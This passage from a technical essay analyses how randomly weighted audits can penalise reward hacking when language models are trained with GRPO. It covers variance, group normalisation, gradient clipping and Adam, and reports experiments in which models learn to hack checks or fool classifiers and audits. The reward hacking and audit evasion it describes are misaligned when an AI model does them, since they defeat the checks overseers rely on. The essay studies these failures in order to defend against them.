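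Christiano's proposal doesn't train on the cases that nobody checks, whereas with weighted audits in GRPO, an undetected hack still gets its 1.2 and makes hacking more likely. A program could avoid this by training only on audited outputs. Li and colleagues tried a version of this that dropped every group without an audit, though it chose the groups by how few of their outputs passed rather than at random. In a single run, hacking fell to 0.04% of outputs, but outputs grew longer, and 34.4% of the answers to new problems contained no result, nearly always because they reached the length limit.

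Even if a policy can't foresee an audit, it might influence the result. In the setup Wei Dai describes, the correct answer comes from people or systems that haven't seen the model's output. Audits of code or proofs can't work this way, because somebody has to examine the output. Countdown-Code comes close, since its audit takes the original numbers and target from outside the two files the model can edit.

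In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that any grading system is a physical thing that the model could affect. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for such tampering. His reply concerns supervised learning, in which a program compares the model's output with a label. In reinforcement learning, an output that happened to fool the audit would keep its reward of 1.2 and become more likely, so the audit's data and code have to be out of the model's reach.

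### From the average reward to the average update

A correct average reward is useful only if it leads to a correct average update. Li and colleagues prove that it does when the program computes advantages by subtracting the group's average reward without also dividing by the spread.

Let πᵢ be the probability of auditing hack i, cᵢ the reward it gets if the audit catches it, and a the reward it gets otherwise. Its average reward is a + πᵢ × (cᵢ − a). An advantage is a reward minus an average of rewards, so its average depends only on the average rewards in the group. The gradient is a sum of advantages times fixed directions, so the average gradient also depends only on those average rewards. The design of the audits therefore affects the average gradient only through πᵢ × (cᵢ − a) for each hack (Lemma 1 in their paper).

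In Countdown-Code, auditing every example and giving caught hacks a reward of −0.8 makes this product 1 × (−2) = −2. Auditing 28% of examples and giving caught hacks −5.94 makes it 0.28 × (−7.14), which is also −2. Auditing 28% but keeping the reward at −0.8 makes it only −0.56.

In an example group of four hacks and four honest failures, the average reward without audits is 0.7, so each hack has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the program audits every hack and gives it a reward of −0.8, the advantages change sign, to −0.5 for each hack and +0.5 for each failure. The table shows what happens when the program instead audits each hack independently with probability 0.28 and gives each audited hack a reward of −5.94.

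| Hacks caught | Chance | Average advantage of the four hacks | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.39 | +0.39 |
| 2 | 24% | −1.29 | +1.29 |
| 3 | 6% | −2.18 | +2.18 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −3.07 | +3.07 |

Weighting each row by its chance gives −0.5 for the hacks, the same as auditing everything. But no single row equals −0.5, and in 27% of such groups the program catches no hacks and the update favours hacking. When it catches exactly one of the four, that hack has an advantage of −5.75 and the three it missed have +1.39 each. That is more than they would have had without any audit, because the caught hack lowers the average that the program subtracts.

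The program could also audit the group as a whole, checking either all four hacks or none. The hacks' average advantage is then −3.07 in the 28% of cases with an audit and +0.5 in the other 72%, which again averages to −0.5. Lemma 1 covers this case because its proof doesn't require the audits to be independent. Checking outputs together or separately changes only how much individual updates vary around the average.

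With a reward of −0.8 for caught hacks and no weight, hacks in the same group would have an average advantage of +0.22. Random audits would more than halve the push towards hacking, but the policy would still learn to hack. In this group, at an audit probability of 28%, the push turns negative only if the reward for caught hacks is below about −2.4.

The lemma applies to the raw gradient for one batch, at the policy that produced it. It no longer holds if rewards are divided by their spread in the group, because that spread depends on which hacks the audits happen to catch. The optimizer can also change the step size in ways that don't average out. And each update changes the policy that produces the next batch, so two programs with the same average update at every policy can still end up with different models. In Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs, the model trained with weighted audits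 was 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than a model trained with an unweighted design that used about as many audits. Full audits would give the same average update as weighted audits without division by the spread, but the model trained with full audits stayed within about two points of the unweighted design.

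## Estimating the noise that a large weight adds

Random audits with the right weights give the correct average update, but each update depends on which hacks the audits happen to catch. The lower the audit probability, the more the updates scatter around that average.

### The variance of one weighted correction

Let d be the change in reward that a hack should get, which is −2 in Countdown-Code. The program applies d/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The variance is the average of the squared change minus the square of the average:

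Var = p × (d/p)² − d² = d² × (1 − p) / p.

At p = 0.28, the variance is 4 × 0.72 / 0.28 = 10.3. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a value typically falls from its average. Here it is 3.2, which is larger than the change itself. It grows to 6 at p = 0.1 and to almost 20 at p = 0.01. A correct answer adds no noise if the audit is accurate, because its d is zero.

Suppose a batch contains n hacks and the program audits each one independently. The variances add up to n × d² × (1 − p) / p, while the intended total change is n × d. The standard deviation as a share of the intended total is therefore

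√((1 − p) / (n × p)).

The product n × p is the average number of hacks that the audits catch. When p is small, the numerator is close to 1, so the error depends almost entirely on that average. The error is 30% when the audits catch an average of ten hacks out of 100, and 32% when they catch an average of ten out of 10,000.

A large weight adds no information. At an audit rate of p = 0.01, one caught hack counts as 100, but it is still only one observation.

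### A batch with 64 hacks

If a quarter of the outputs in a batch of 256 are hacks, the batch contains 64 of them. The table shows how many the audits catch and how far the total correction typically is from the intended one.

| Audit probability | Hacks caught on average | Batches with no caught hack | Typical error in the total correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 17.9 | almost none | 20% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.1% | 38% |
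| 0.05 | 3.2 | 4% | 54% |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 27% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 53% | 124% |

In the last row, 53% of batches contain no caught hack. In these batches, all 64 hacks keep the full reward for passing, and the update makes hacking more likely. In 34% of batches, exactly one hack is caught and gets a change of −200, which is 100 times what a single hack should get and about 1.6 times what all 64 should get together. In 11% of batches, two hacks are caught, and together they get about three times the intended total.

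A large correction can have roughly the right total and still push the policy in a poor direction, because the gradient for a hack lowers the probability of everything in that output, including its word choice and any correct arithmetic. Suppose each gradient has one part that all hacks share, such as changing the target, and an equally large part that is specific to that output and unrelated to the others. Over 64 fully audited hacks, the shared parts add up to 64 units. The specific parts mostly cancel and come to about √64 = 8, so the shared part is eight times as large. With 18 caught hacks, the ratio is about 4. With one, it is 1, and the update pushes as hard against that output's specific features as against hacking.

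By the same calculation, if training goes well and the number of hacks per batch falls from 64 to 3, the audits catch none in 37% of batches even at p = 0.28. Each missed hack does the same damage as before, but there are fewer of them, so missing them all matters less than it would at the start.

### What the weight does to audit mistakes

A wrong verdict gets the same weight as a correct one. Suppose the batch also contains 64 correct answers and the audit wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers it checks. At p = 0.28, about one correct answer per batch gets a change of −7.1. At p = 0.01, a correct answer is wrongly flagged in only about one batch in 31, but it gets a change of −200. The average change is the same at both rates, but at the lower rate a single wrong verdict can dominate an update, and most steps would not show the problem.

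Some audits return a score instead of a verdict, for instance when a person grades an essay. If the score has a random error with standard deviation s, the weighted error adds

s² / p

to the variance for every output that might be audited, including the good ones. With s = 0.5, the added standard deviation is about 0.9 at p = 0.28 and 5 at p = 0.01. A grader whose errors would barely matter in a full audit can therefore be too imprecise for a rare one.

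### Why training can fail when the average is right

The errors would average out if the policy stayed the same, but it changes with every update. Several batches with no caught hacks make hacks more common, and one very large correction can damage abilities that later updates have to rebuild.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) studies the same pattern with a different kind of weight. When a model rarely succeeds at a task, researchers sometimes give it hints so that it has more successes to learn from. Hints also change which successes appear, so an exact correction multiplies each output's contribution by π/q, the output's probability without hints divided by its probability with them. An output that the hints make rarer gets a large weight.

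If each of the N outputs in a batch has probability q of being a particular successful output, the batch misses that output with probability (1 − q)^N. If the output appears once, it contributes 1 / (N × q) times its correct average. With N = 64 hacks and an audit probability of q = 0.01, these formulas give the 53% and the factor of 1.6 from the example above. Kim and Barke call this variance "bimodal" because an update gets either nothing from the rare output or far too much.

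Kim and Barke tested the effect in a small simulation. The starting policy produced outputs worth a reward of 1 about 60% of the time. The hinted policy produced them only about three times in 100,000 and was much more likely to produce outputs worth 0.5. They ran 256 training runs at each batch size. With weighted outputs from the hinted policy, over 80% of runs ended with an average reward below 0.9 at a batch size of 16, and 5.5% did at 256. When training used the ordinary policy's own outputs and no weights, every run reached 0.9, although the average update was the same.

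The weights in this simulation were about 20,000, far larger than an audit would need, and they came from changing which outputs the policy produces. So the simulation is weak evidence about how low an audit rate can safely go, but it shows that an unbiased update can lead to a bad policy.

Large corrections also make it hard to choose a step size. If the step is small enough for a change of −200, ordinary rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 have very little effect, but a step suited to those rewards changes the policy abruptly whenever an audit finds a hack.

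The same difficulty arises whenever some decisions matter far more than others. Suppose a user would pay one cent to improve most decisions and $10,000 to improve a few. If the program scales rewards to fit the large ones, the small ones hardly count, even if they matter just as much in total. One remedy is to train on the important decisions more often and shrink their rewards by the same factor. If they appear 10,000 times as often, each can count as $1. Rare auditing does the reverse, since it means checking for hacks less often and penalizing them more. The remedy requires knowing in advance which decisions are important, and if there are only a few of them, scaling doesn't add more examples to learn from.

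Noise may also explain why weighted audits reduced accuracy for Li and colleagues in Countdown-Code. Part of the loss came from unfinished answers. With weights, between 3.3% and 13.9% of answers reached the length limit, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% for the unweighted design. When the model was allowed to continue its unfinished answers to twice the limit, only 9 out of 1,779 became correct. Among complete answers, the model trained with weights was still 4.5 to 5.9 points less accurate.

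Because full audits reduce accuracy only slightly, Li and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to the randomness of the estimate and to how the program distributes its audits. They have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss.

### Auditing whole groups or single outputs

Auditing single outputs and auditing whole groups can give the same average update but different amounts of noise. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman measured the noise of both methods on fixed records of software engineering work, without training a model, as Li and colleagues describe. The formulas show why either method can be the noisier one.

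For whole groups, Li and colleagues consider a correction that works on advantages. If the program audits a group with probability q, it divides the change in each advantage by q. The variance of an output's advantage is then

((1 − q) / q) × (A_full − A_cheap)²,

where A_full is the advantage after a full audit and A_cheap is the advantage from the cheap check alone.

In the earlier group of four hacks and four honest failures, a full audit changes every advantage by 1, up or down, when there is no division by the spread of rewards. With an audit probability of 0.28, both methods use an average of 1.12 audits on this group.

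| Variance of | Auditing single outputs | Auditing the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| one hack's advantage | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| one failure's advantage | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| the average advantage of the four hacks | 0.64 | 2.6 |

When the program audits single outputs, an individual hack's advantage varies more, because a caught hack gets a heavy penalty while the uncaught ones get a bonus. But the average over the four hacks varies less, because the program usually catches some of them.

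Auditing single outputs is less noisy if the four hacks are nearly identical, because then only their average advantage matters. Auditing the whole group is less noisy if their gradients have little in common, because then individual advantages matter more. The variances of all eight advantages add up to 36 for single outputs and about 21 for the whole group.

Similar hacks can still cause noise in practice. In one LeetCode experiment by Li and colleagues, training went worse when the program audited part of each group, without inverse-probability weights, than when it audited whole groups. In a single update they examined, much of the noise depended on which of several similar hacks received the penalty. They did not establish that this noise caused the worse training.

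### Correcting only what a prediction gets wrong

The variance depends on the square of the change that the audit has to make. If the program can predict most of that change, it can apply the prediction to every passing output and use audits only to correct the prediction's errors. Let b be the predicted change for an output. The program changes the reward by

b + (m / p) × (d − b),

where m is again 1 for an audited output and 0 for any other. The average is b + (d − b) = d, whatever the prediction, and the variance is

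(d − b)² × (1 − p) / p.

Suppose a small classifier, trained on earlier audits, assigns each hack a 90% chance of being a hack and each correct answer a 10% chance. The predicted change in reward is then −1.8 for hacks and −0.2 for correct answers. At p = 0.01, an unaudited hack's reward changes by −1.8, and an audited hack's changes by −1.8 + 100 × (−0.2) = −21.8, instead of −200 without the classifier. An audited correct answer's reward changes by −0.2 + 100 × 0.2 = +19.8, which on average offsets the −0.2 given to unaudited correct answers.

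The variance per hack falls from 396 to about 4. Correct answers, which had no variance before, now also have about 4 each. For a batch with 64 hacks and 64 correct answers, the total variance falls from about 25,300 to about 500.

Even a constant prediction of −1 for every passing output halves the total, because the audit then corrects an error of 1 on all 128 outputs instead of making a change of 2 on half of them. If the classifier misclassified every output, the total would rise to about 41,000.

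The average stays right in each case, as long as the program makes its predictions before it draws the audits. So if the policy learns to fool the classifier, hacks that the classifier mistakes for correct answers still lose 2 on average, but with the full noise of rare audits.

### Where to spend a fixed number of audits

The program can also reduce the noise by auditing some outputs more often than others. Suppose it can afford B audits in a batch and gives output i the audit probability pᵢ. It has to minimise

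Σ E[dᵢ²] × (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = B,

where E[dᵢ²] is the average squared change that it expects for that output. At the best allocation, moving a little audit probability from one output to another makes no difference, which requires E[dᵢ²] / pᵢ² to be the same for all outputs. Therefore

pᵢ ∝ √E[dᵢ²],

with no probability above 1. If audits differ in cost, the program divides E[dᵢ²] by the cost before taking the square root. If some outputs have longer gradients, it multiplies the result by the length.

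If a hack should lose 2, E[dᵢ²] is 4 times the chance that the output is a hack, so the audit probability should be proportional to the square root of that chance. Suppose a program can run 10 audits for 100 passing outputs. Twenty of the outputs look suspicious and each have an 81% chance of being a hack, while the other 80 each have a 1% chance.

| How the program chooses | Audit probability, suspicious | Audit probability, others | Total variance |
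|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | 10% | 10% | 612 |
| In proportion to the square root of the hack chance | 34.6% | 3.8% | 202 |
| In proportion to the hack chance | 47.6% | 0.6% | 612 |

Auditing in proportion to suspicion does no better here than auditing at random. It catches more hacks, but a hack among the unsuspicious outputs is rarely audited and gets a weight of 170 when it is. The two policies always have the same total variance if no audit probability reaches 1.

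An error in the estimated chances has the same effect. If the program wrongly estimates that some kind of output is almost never a hack, it catches few of these hacks and gives each one it catches a huge weight. A minimum audit probability for every output limits that weight. In Li and colleagues' experiments, distributing the whole-group correction's audits to reduce its variance, with a minimum probability of 0.1, recovered most of the accuracy that the correction had lost, though only in a single run.

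### Smaller weights and more data

An estimator can also accept a small bias in exchange for less noise. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on matching distributions when only an audited sample has accurate measurements, does this with self-normalised weights, also called Hájek weights. Its estimator divides by the sum of the audited outputs' weights instead of the total number of outputs.

Suppose 128 outputs pass and the program audits each with probability 0.05. On average it would make 6.4 audits, but this time it makes 10, and 5 of them find hacks. The ordinary weight of 20 gives an estimate of 100 hacks. Self-normalised weights give 5/10 × 128 = 64. They remove the error from the number of audits, but not the error from which outputs the program audited. They also don't help when a batch has no audits.

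The program could also use a weight below 1/p. For n hacks, the weight that minimises the average squared error in one batch's total correction is

n / (n × p + 1 − p).

With 64 hacks and p = 0.01, the weight is about 39 instead of 100, and the squared error falls by about 60%. But hacks then average 1.2 − 0.39 × 2 = 0.41, still more than the 0.2 for an honest failure. The smaller weight gives a better estimate for a single batch, but training would still favour hacks over honest failures. The bias has the same direction in every batch, whereas the noise is independent between batches.

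In a simulation by Kim and Barke, training without weights settled on outputs worth 0.5, while training with weights eventually found the outputs worth 1. The simulation used exact gradients, so it had no sampling noise.

The program can also average over more data by using larger batches or smaller steps. To bring the typical error in the total correction down to 20%, it needs data containing about 25 × (1 − p) / p hacks. The table assumes that half of all outputs pass and that half of the passing outputs are hacks.

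| Audit probability | Batches of 256 | Outputs generated | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1 | about 260 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 900 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 9,900 | 50 |

Reaching the same precision at the lowest audit rate takes slightly more audits and 39 times as many outputs. In training, a lower audit rate saves audits only if the program can tolerate more noise, whereas the town could inspect less without losing deterrence.

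Smaller steps make the policy change more slowly, so it averages over several batches. To keep the error at 20% with p = 0.01, each step would have to be about 39 times smaller than with p = 0.28, and training would take about 39 times as long.

### An experiment with a constant expected fine

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's trade-off directly in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by changing the audit probability p while holding p × F at 1. Their low-compute check was a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers is better. Their audit used the average score of two larger reward models, which they called the gold reward. All scores were measured in standard deviations across a reference set of answers.

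An unaudited answer received the cheap score. An audited answer received

gold score − F × max(0, overrating − tolerance),

where the overrating is the cheap score minus the gold score. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that 10% of the starting model's answers exceeded it. They chose an expected fine of 1 after short pilot runs. Expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3 had closed only 17% and 20% of the gap in overrating between training without audits and training on the gold reward, while a fine of 1 closed 44%.

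The model had 1.7 billion parameters, and each run lasted 600 steps with 64 prompts and 8 answers to each. Because audits feed the gold reward into training, Wang and colleagues needed another measure of success. They had two models from an unrelated family judge the trained model's answers to 300 prompts against the starting model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over the two judges.

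The capture index in the table is the share of the cheap score's improvement that doesn't appear in the gold reward. Each row averages three runs, except the last, which averages two.

| Audit probability | Fine | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
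| 1 | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Across the three combinations with p × F = 1, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit probability (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand that a slope within 0.03 of zero would agree with Becker's prediction of equal deterrence, and that a clearly positive slope would favour frequent checks. The slope was nearly the same for each judge. But most of the gain came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%, and the win rate hardly changed between 5% and 20%.

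Audits at 2% with a fine of 50 halved the capture index but barely improved the answers. The gold score was 1.72, compared with 1.67 without audits, so the index must have fallen mainly because the cheap score rose less. The fines taught the model to stop earning some undeserved reward.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to variance. In their algorithm, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven answers to the same prompt. The lowest advantage during training was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20%, and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined answers dominated each update. The researchers didn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards, which would have limited these values. An advantage of −28.7 for one answer also adds about 4 to the advantage of each of the other seven, whatever their quality.

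If 10% of the 512 answers in a step exceed the tolerance, the calculation used for the 64 hacks gives about one fine per step at a 2% audit rate, with no fines in 36% of steps. At a 5% audit rate, about 8% of steps have no fines, and at 20% almost every step has several. This is consistent with the small gain at the lowest audit rate, though the share of answers above the tolerance may have changed during training.

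There is another explanation. Frequent audits also replace more cheap scores with gold ones. On average, an answer that the cheap check overrates by ρ loses

p × ρ + max(0, ρ − tolerance).

The second term, the expected fine, was the same in all three conditions. The first term was ten times as large at an audit rate of 20% as at 2%, so the model trained with frequent audits also learned from a more accurate reward.

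To check this, Wang and colleagues ran audits without fines at a rate of 5%. The win rate rose by 0.014 over training without audits, compared with 0.043 when audited answers also faced fines. This suggests that the fines produced most of the gain at that rate. Wang and colleagues didn't run the same control at 20%. If the gain from gold scores grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 0.056 at 20%, more than the 0.048 gained with fines. It probably grows more slowly, since training entirely on gold scores gained only 0.091, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain at 20% comes from the fines.

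The audit experiments also tested only one expected fine and one pairing of model and cheap check, both built from the same 1.7-billion-parameter base. Wang and colleagues didn't have the computing resources to test larger models. A run that combines rare audits with a method that lowers variance, such as a predicted correction, would test their explanation more directly. If variance is the main problem, that run should recover much of the gain from frequent audits without using more gold scores.

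## Checking whether the training algorithm applies the full weight

In Countdown-Code, a caught hack gets a reward of −5.94 if the program audits 28% of passing outputs, and −198.8 if it audits 1%. Before that reward changes the model, many GRPO programs divide advantages by the spread of rewards in the group and clip gradients that are too long, and then an optimizer rescales the result. Each step can cap the effect of a large weight, much as limited liability caps a fine. When that happens, the average update is no longer the one the weight should produce.

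### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group normalisation divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the K rewards in the group. A very low reward increases σ as well as the distance from the average, so the two largely cancel. No advantage can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, for the following reason:

1. Let e be the difference between one output's reward and the group's average. The differences for all K outputs add up to zero, so those for the other K − 1 outputs add up to −e.
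2. If several numbers have a fixed total, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are equal. The squares of the other K − 1 differences therefore add up to at least e² / (K − 1).
3. By the definition of σ, all K squares add up to (K − 1) × σ². So e² + e² / (K − 1) ≤ (K − 1) × σ².
4. The left side equals e² × K / (K − 1), which gives |e| / σ ≤ (K − 1) / √K.

The penalized output's advantage has a lower limit of −2.47 in a group of eight and −3.75 in a group of sixteen, however large the penalty. Li and colleagues prove this bound and also show that as one reward falls without limit, every other output's advantage approaches +1/√K, where K is the group size. For a group of eight, that is 0.35.

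The table shows this for the earlier group of four hacks and four honest failures when an audit catches exactly one hack.

| Audit probability | Reward for the caught hack | Its advantage before division | Its advantage after division | Each uncaught hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | −5.94 | −5.75 | −2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | −18.8 | −17.0 | −2.47 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| 0.01 | −198.8 | −174.5 | −2.47 | +0.36 | +0.35 |

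The penalty in the last row is more than 30 times the penalty in the first row, but the caught hack's advantage is only 2% larger. The three uncaught hacks gain about as much as the honest failures.

In some groups the size of the penalty makes no difference. If a group has one hack and seven honest failures, the caught hack gets a normalised advantage of −2.47 whether its reward is −0.8 or −198.8. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, points out that the squared advantages in a normalised group add up to K − 1, however large or small the differences in reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two outputs, only the sign of the difference in reward affects the advantages.

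### The minimum audit rate under normalisation

Li and colleagues calculate the average push on the four hacks by adding up the hacks' advantages, dividing by the size of the group, and averaging over every possible result of the audits. The push is +0.468 without audits and −0.468 when the program audits every hack. With weighted audits at a probability of 0.28, it is +0.016, so on average the update neither encourages nor discourages hacking. By the same calculation, the push is about +0.25 at a probability of 0.1 and +0.44 at 0.01. Rare audits can't change the average by much because there is a limit to how far an audit can lower a caught hack's advantage.

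The town had the same problem when residents owned too little to pay a large fine, because the limit on fines set a minimum inspection rate. In a group with one hack and seven failures, the hack's advantage is +2.47 if it isn't caught and −2.47 if an audit catches it. With audit probability p, its average advantage is (1 − 2p) × 2.47, which is negative only if p is more than one half. In the group with four hacks, the hacks' average advantage can't be negative if the audit probability is below about 0.25, even with an infinite penalty.

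Li and colleagues also ran weighted audits in Countdown-Code with normalisation. Hacks made up 19.06% of outputs in the last ten steps, compared with 0.82% in the matching run without normalisation. Hacking had started at about 25%, so the weighted penalty reduced it a little and then stopped working. The normalised run also used more audits, 1,832 against 1,341, because the audit budget was a share of passing outputs and hacks kept passing. More of its outputs were correct in the last ten steps, 42.5% against 38.7%. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference in correctness may be chance, but the gap in hacking is large and fits the calculation.

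The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. Alternatively, the program can keep the division and then apply the weight to the change in the normalised advantages, as the whole-group correction does. In the group with four hacks, each hack's normalised advantage changes from +0.94 to −0.94. With an audit probability of 0.28, an audited hack's advantage becomes 0.94 − 1.87 / 0.28 = −5.75, far below the cap of −2.47. Li and colleagues had to switch off the training program's own normalisation to do this, because a second division would have undone the correction.

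Normalisation causes a similar bias whenever chance decides the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* analyses a model that learns to predict the probability of an event and gets a reward that depends on whether the event happens. The average advantage is proportional to the correct one if the program doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. Dividing makes the average wrong by an amount that depends on the current policy, because the spread differs depending on whether the event happens. With audits, the chance event is whether an audit catches a hack.

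The cap also depends on how many values the program normalises together. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a GRPO program for agents that work in many steps. The program pools the values from every step of about four attempts, up to 200 in total, instead of using one value per attempt. With 200 values, the cap is about 14 instead of 1.5.

### Shortening long gradients

Gradient clipping protects a model from abrupt changes. If the gradient is longer than a threshold c, the program shrinks it to length c and keeps its direction. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in both of their environments.

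Suppose that the update from an unaudited batch pushes towards hacking with a strength of 0.5, and that a full audit would change this to −0.5. A program audits one batch in ten and gives the change, which is −1, a weight of 10. The push in an audited batch is then 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, and the average over all batches is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−9.5) = −0.5,

as intended. But if the program clips at 1, the −9.5 becomes −1 and the average becomes 0.45 − 0.1 = +0.35. Training now favours hacking.

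| Share of batches audited | Push in an audited batch | Average push | Average push after clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −9.5 | −0.5 | +0.35 |
| 1% | −99.5 | −0.5 | +0.485 |

In this example, the clipped average pushes against hacking only if the program audits more than a third of batches. If it audits fewer, the clipping threshold has to be higher, above 4.5 for audits of 10% of batches and above 49.5 for audits of 1%.

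Clipping also shrinks the rest of the audited batch's gradient. At an audit rate of 10%, the part that rewards correct arithmetic shrinks by the same factor of 9.5. Kim and Barke separate errors of scale, which change the length of the average gradient, from errors of rotation, which change its direction. If the objective has no other terms, an error of scale mainly changes the speed of training. Clipping would cause only an error of scale if it shrank every batch equally, but it mostly shrinks batches with caught hacks, so it also changes the direction.

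*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that clipping only slows training at first if the gradients are exact, but causes an unavoidable bias if they are noisy. If σ now stands for the typical size of the gradient noise, training may settle at a distance of order σ from the right point. Raising the clipping threshold c reduces this distance to σ² / c, but never to zero. The variance of a weighted correction grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the audit rate, so by this formula a tenfold cut in the audit rate requires a threshold about ten times as high to keep the distance the same.

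*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for noise that has a fixed maximum. The average clipped gradient still points towards a lower loss if the threshold is large enough relative to that maximum. The noise from weighted audits has a maximum, but it also grows as 1/p.

In one example in *U-Clip* (2023), clipping produces exactly the gradients of a different problem. Any reliable method then settles at that problem's solution, where the real loss is 1.25, although another point has a real loss of about 0.94. *U-Clip* saves the part of the gradient that clipping removes and adds it to the next step's gradient, so large corrections take effect over several steps. In the example with 1% of batches audited, a push of −99.5 with a threshold of 1 leaves a backlog of −98.5. Each later step applies 1 of it, and the push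 of +0.5 from an unaudited batch cancels another 0.5, so the backlog runs out after about 66 steps. If audits come at regular intervals of 100 steps, the backlog is gone before the next one.

Clipping also helps by preventing the abrupt changes described in the previous section. *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2023) treats the clipping threshold as a trade-off between bias and variance. With rare audits, though, the bias weakens the part of the update that the audits are meant to provide.

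GRPO programs often have a second clipping rule, which limits how far one batch can change the probability of each token. Li and colleagues set this limit at 20%. Once the probability of a token in a caught hack has fallen by more than 20%, the batch stops pushing it down, however large the penalty is. The rule has no effect on the first update from a batch, but it can limit the effect of a heavy penalty when the program uses the same batch several times.

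### Adam's step after one large gradient

After clipping, the gradient goes to the optimizer. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimizers used to train prominent language models. The disclosed ones are variants of Adam or of Muon, a newer method that uses Adam for some parameters.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the method to work with little tuning. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient:

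m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g,

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g².

The parameter then moves by α × m / √v, where α is the step size. Kingma and Ba recommend β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. They also correct both averages for starting at zero, which matters mainly early in training.

Suppose that a parameter's gradient has been zero for a long time and an audit then produces a gradient g. After this step, m is (1 − β₁) × g and v is (1 − β₂) × g². The parameter moves by

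α × (1 − β₁) × g / (√(1 − β₂) × |g|) = ± α × (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂).

The gradient's size cancels, so only its sign affects the step. With the recommended settings the step is 3.16α, whether the weight was 100 or 10,000. With β₂ = 0.99, which Li and colleagues used for their LeetCode runs, the step is α. Kingma and Ba give this expression as an upper limit on the step. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a looser limit that holds for any sequence of gradients, which is 10α with the recommended settings.

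Most parameters also receive ordinary gradients between audits. If these have a typical size of 1 and one gradient has size w, the step at that moment is about

α × 0.1 × w / √(0.999 + 0.001 × w²).

| Size of the rare gradient | Step | Step if it grew in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1α | 0.1α |
| 10 | 0.95α | 1α |
| 100 | 3.0α | 10α |
| 1,000 | 3.2α | 100α |

A weight of 10 has almost its full effect, but a weight of 1,000 has hardly more effect than a weight of 100. The large gradient also stays in the momentum term m for several more steps, which brings the total movement to about 30 times the learning rate α, but this total also levels off as the weight grows.

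The large gradient also affects later steps through v. With β₂ = 0.999, a gradient of size 100 raises v from 1 to about 11, so ordinary gradients move the parameter 3.3 times less than before. They still have only half their normal effect 1,200 steps later.

### Audits that recur

A single large gradient is the extreme case. If audits recur many times within Adam's averaging window of about 1 / (1 − β₂) steps, v, the running average of squared gradients, stays nearly constant. Dividing by √v then amounts to using a smaller step size, which slows training against hacking but doesn't bias its average direction by much.

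In the batch example, the push is +0.5 in an unaudited batch and −0.5 on average. The table gives a parameter's net movement over 100 steps, in units of α, assuming evenly spaced audited batches and no clipping. A negative number means movement away from hacking.

| Batches audited | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.99 | β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 in 10 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| 1 in 100 | +4 | −3 | −5 |

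Auditing one batch in ten makes the movement about six times slower than auditing every batch, whichever β₂ the program uses. When only one batch in 100 is audited, the choice of β₂ matters. With β₂ = 0.95, the averaging window is about 20 steps, so the large gradient drops out of v long before the next audit, and the small pushes towards hacking regain most of their strength. Together they outweigh the one large step against it, although the average gradient is still −0.5. A β₂ of 0.95 is common in the pre-training runs that Dereich and colleagues list, so a program that copies it for audited training could have the same problem.

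*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) analysed the general form of this failure. Researchers had noticed that some batches provide large, informative gradients, but only rarely, and that the influence of these gradients fades quickly. In the paper's example, a parameter x between −1 and 1 has a gradient of C in one step out of three and −1 in the other two. If C is more than 2, the average gradient is positive, so the best value of x is −1. But with a very small β₂, Adam divides the large gradient by almost C, and x ends up at +1, the worst possible value. With C = 10, each cycle of three steps moves x by about α in the right direction, then by about 0.7α and α in the wrong one.

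Reddi and colleagues recommend a large β₂, but they prove that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails. Their modified version, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far, so small gradients are never scaled back up after a large one. With rare audits, one very large correction would therefore make every later step smaller.

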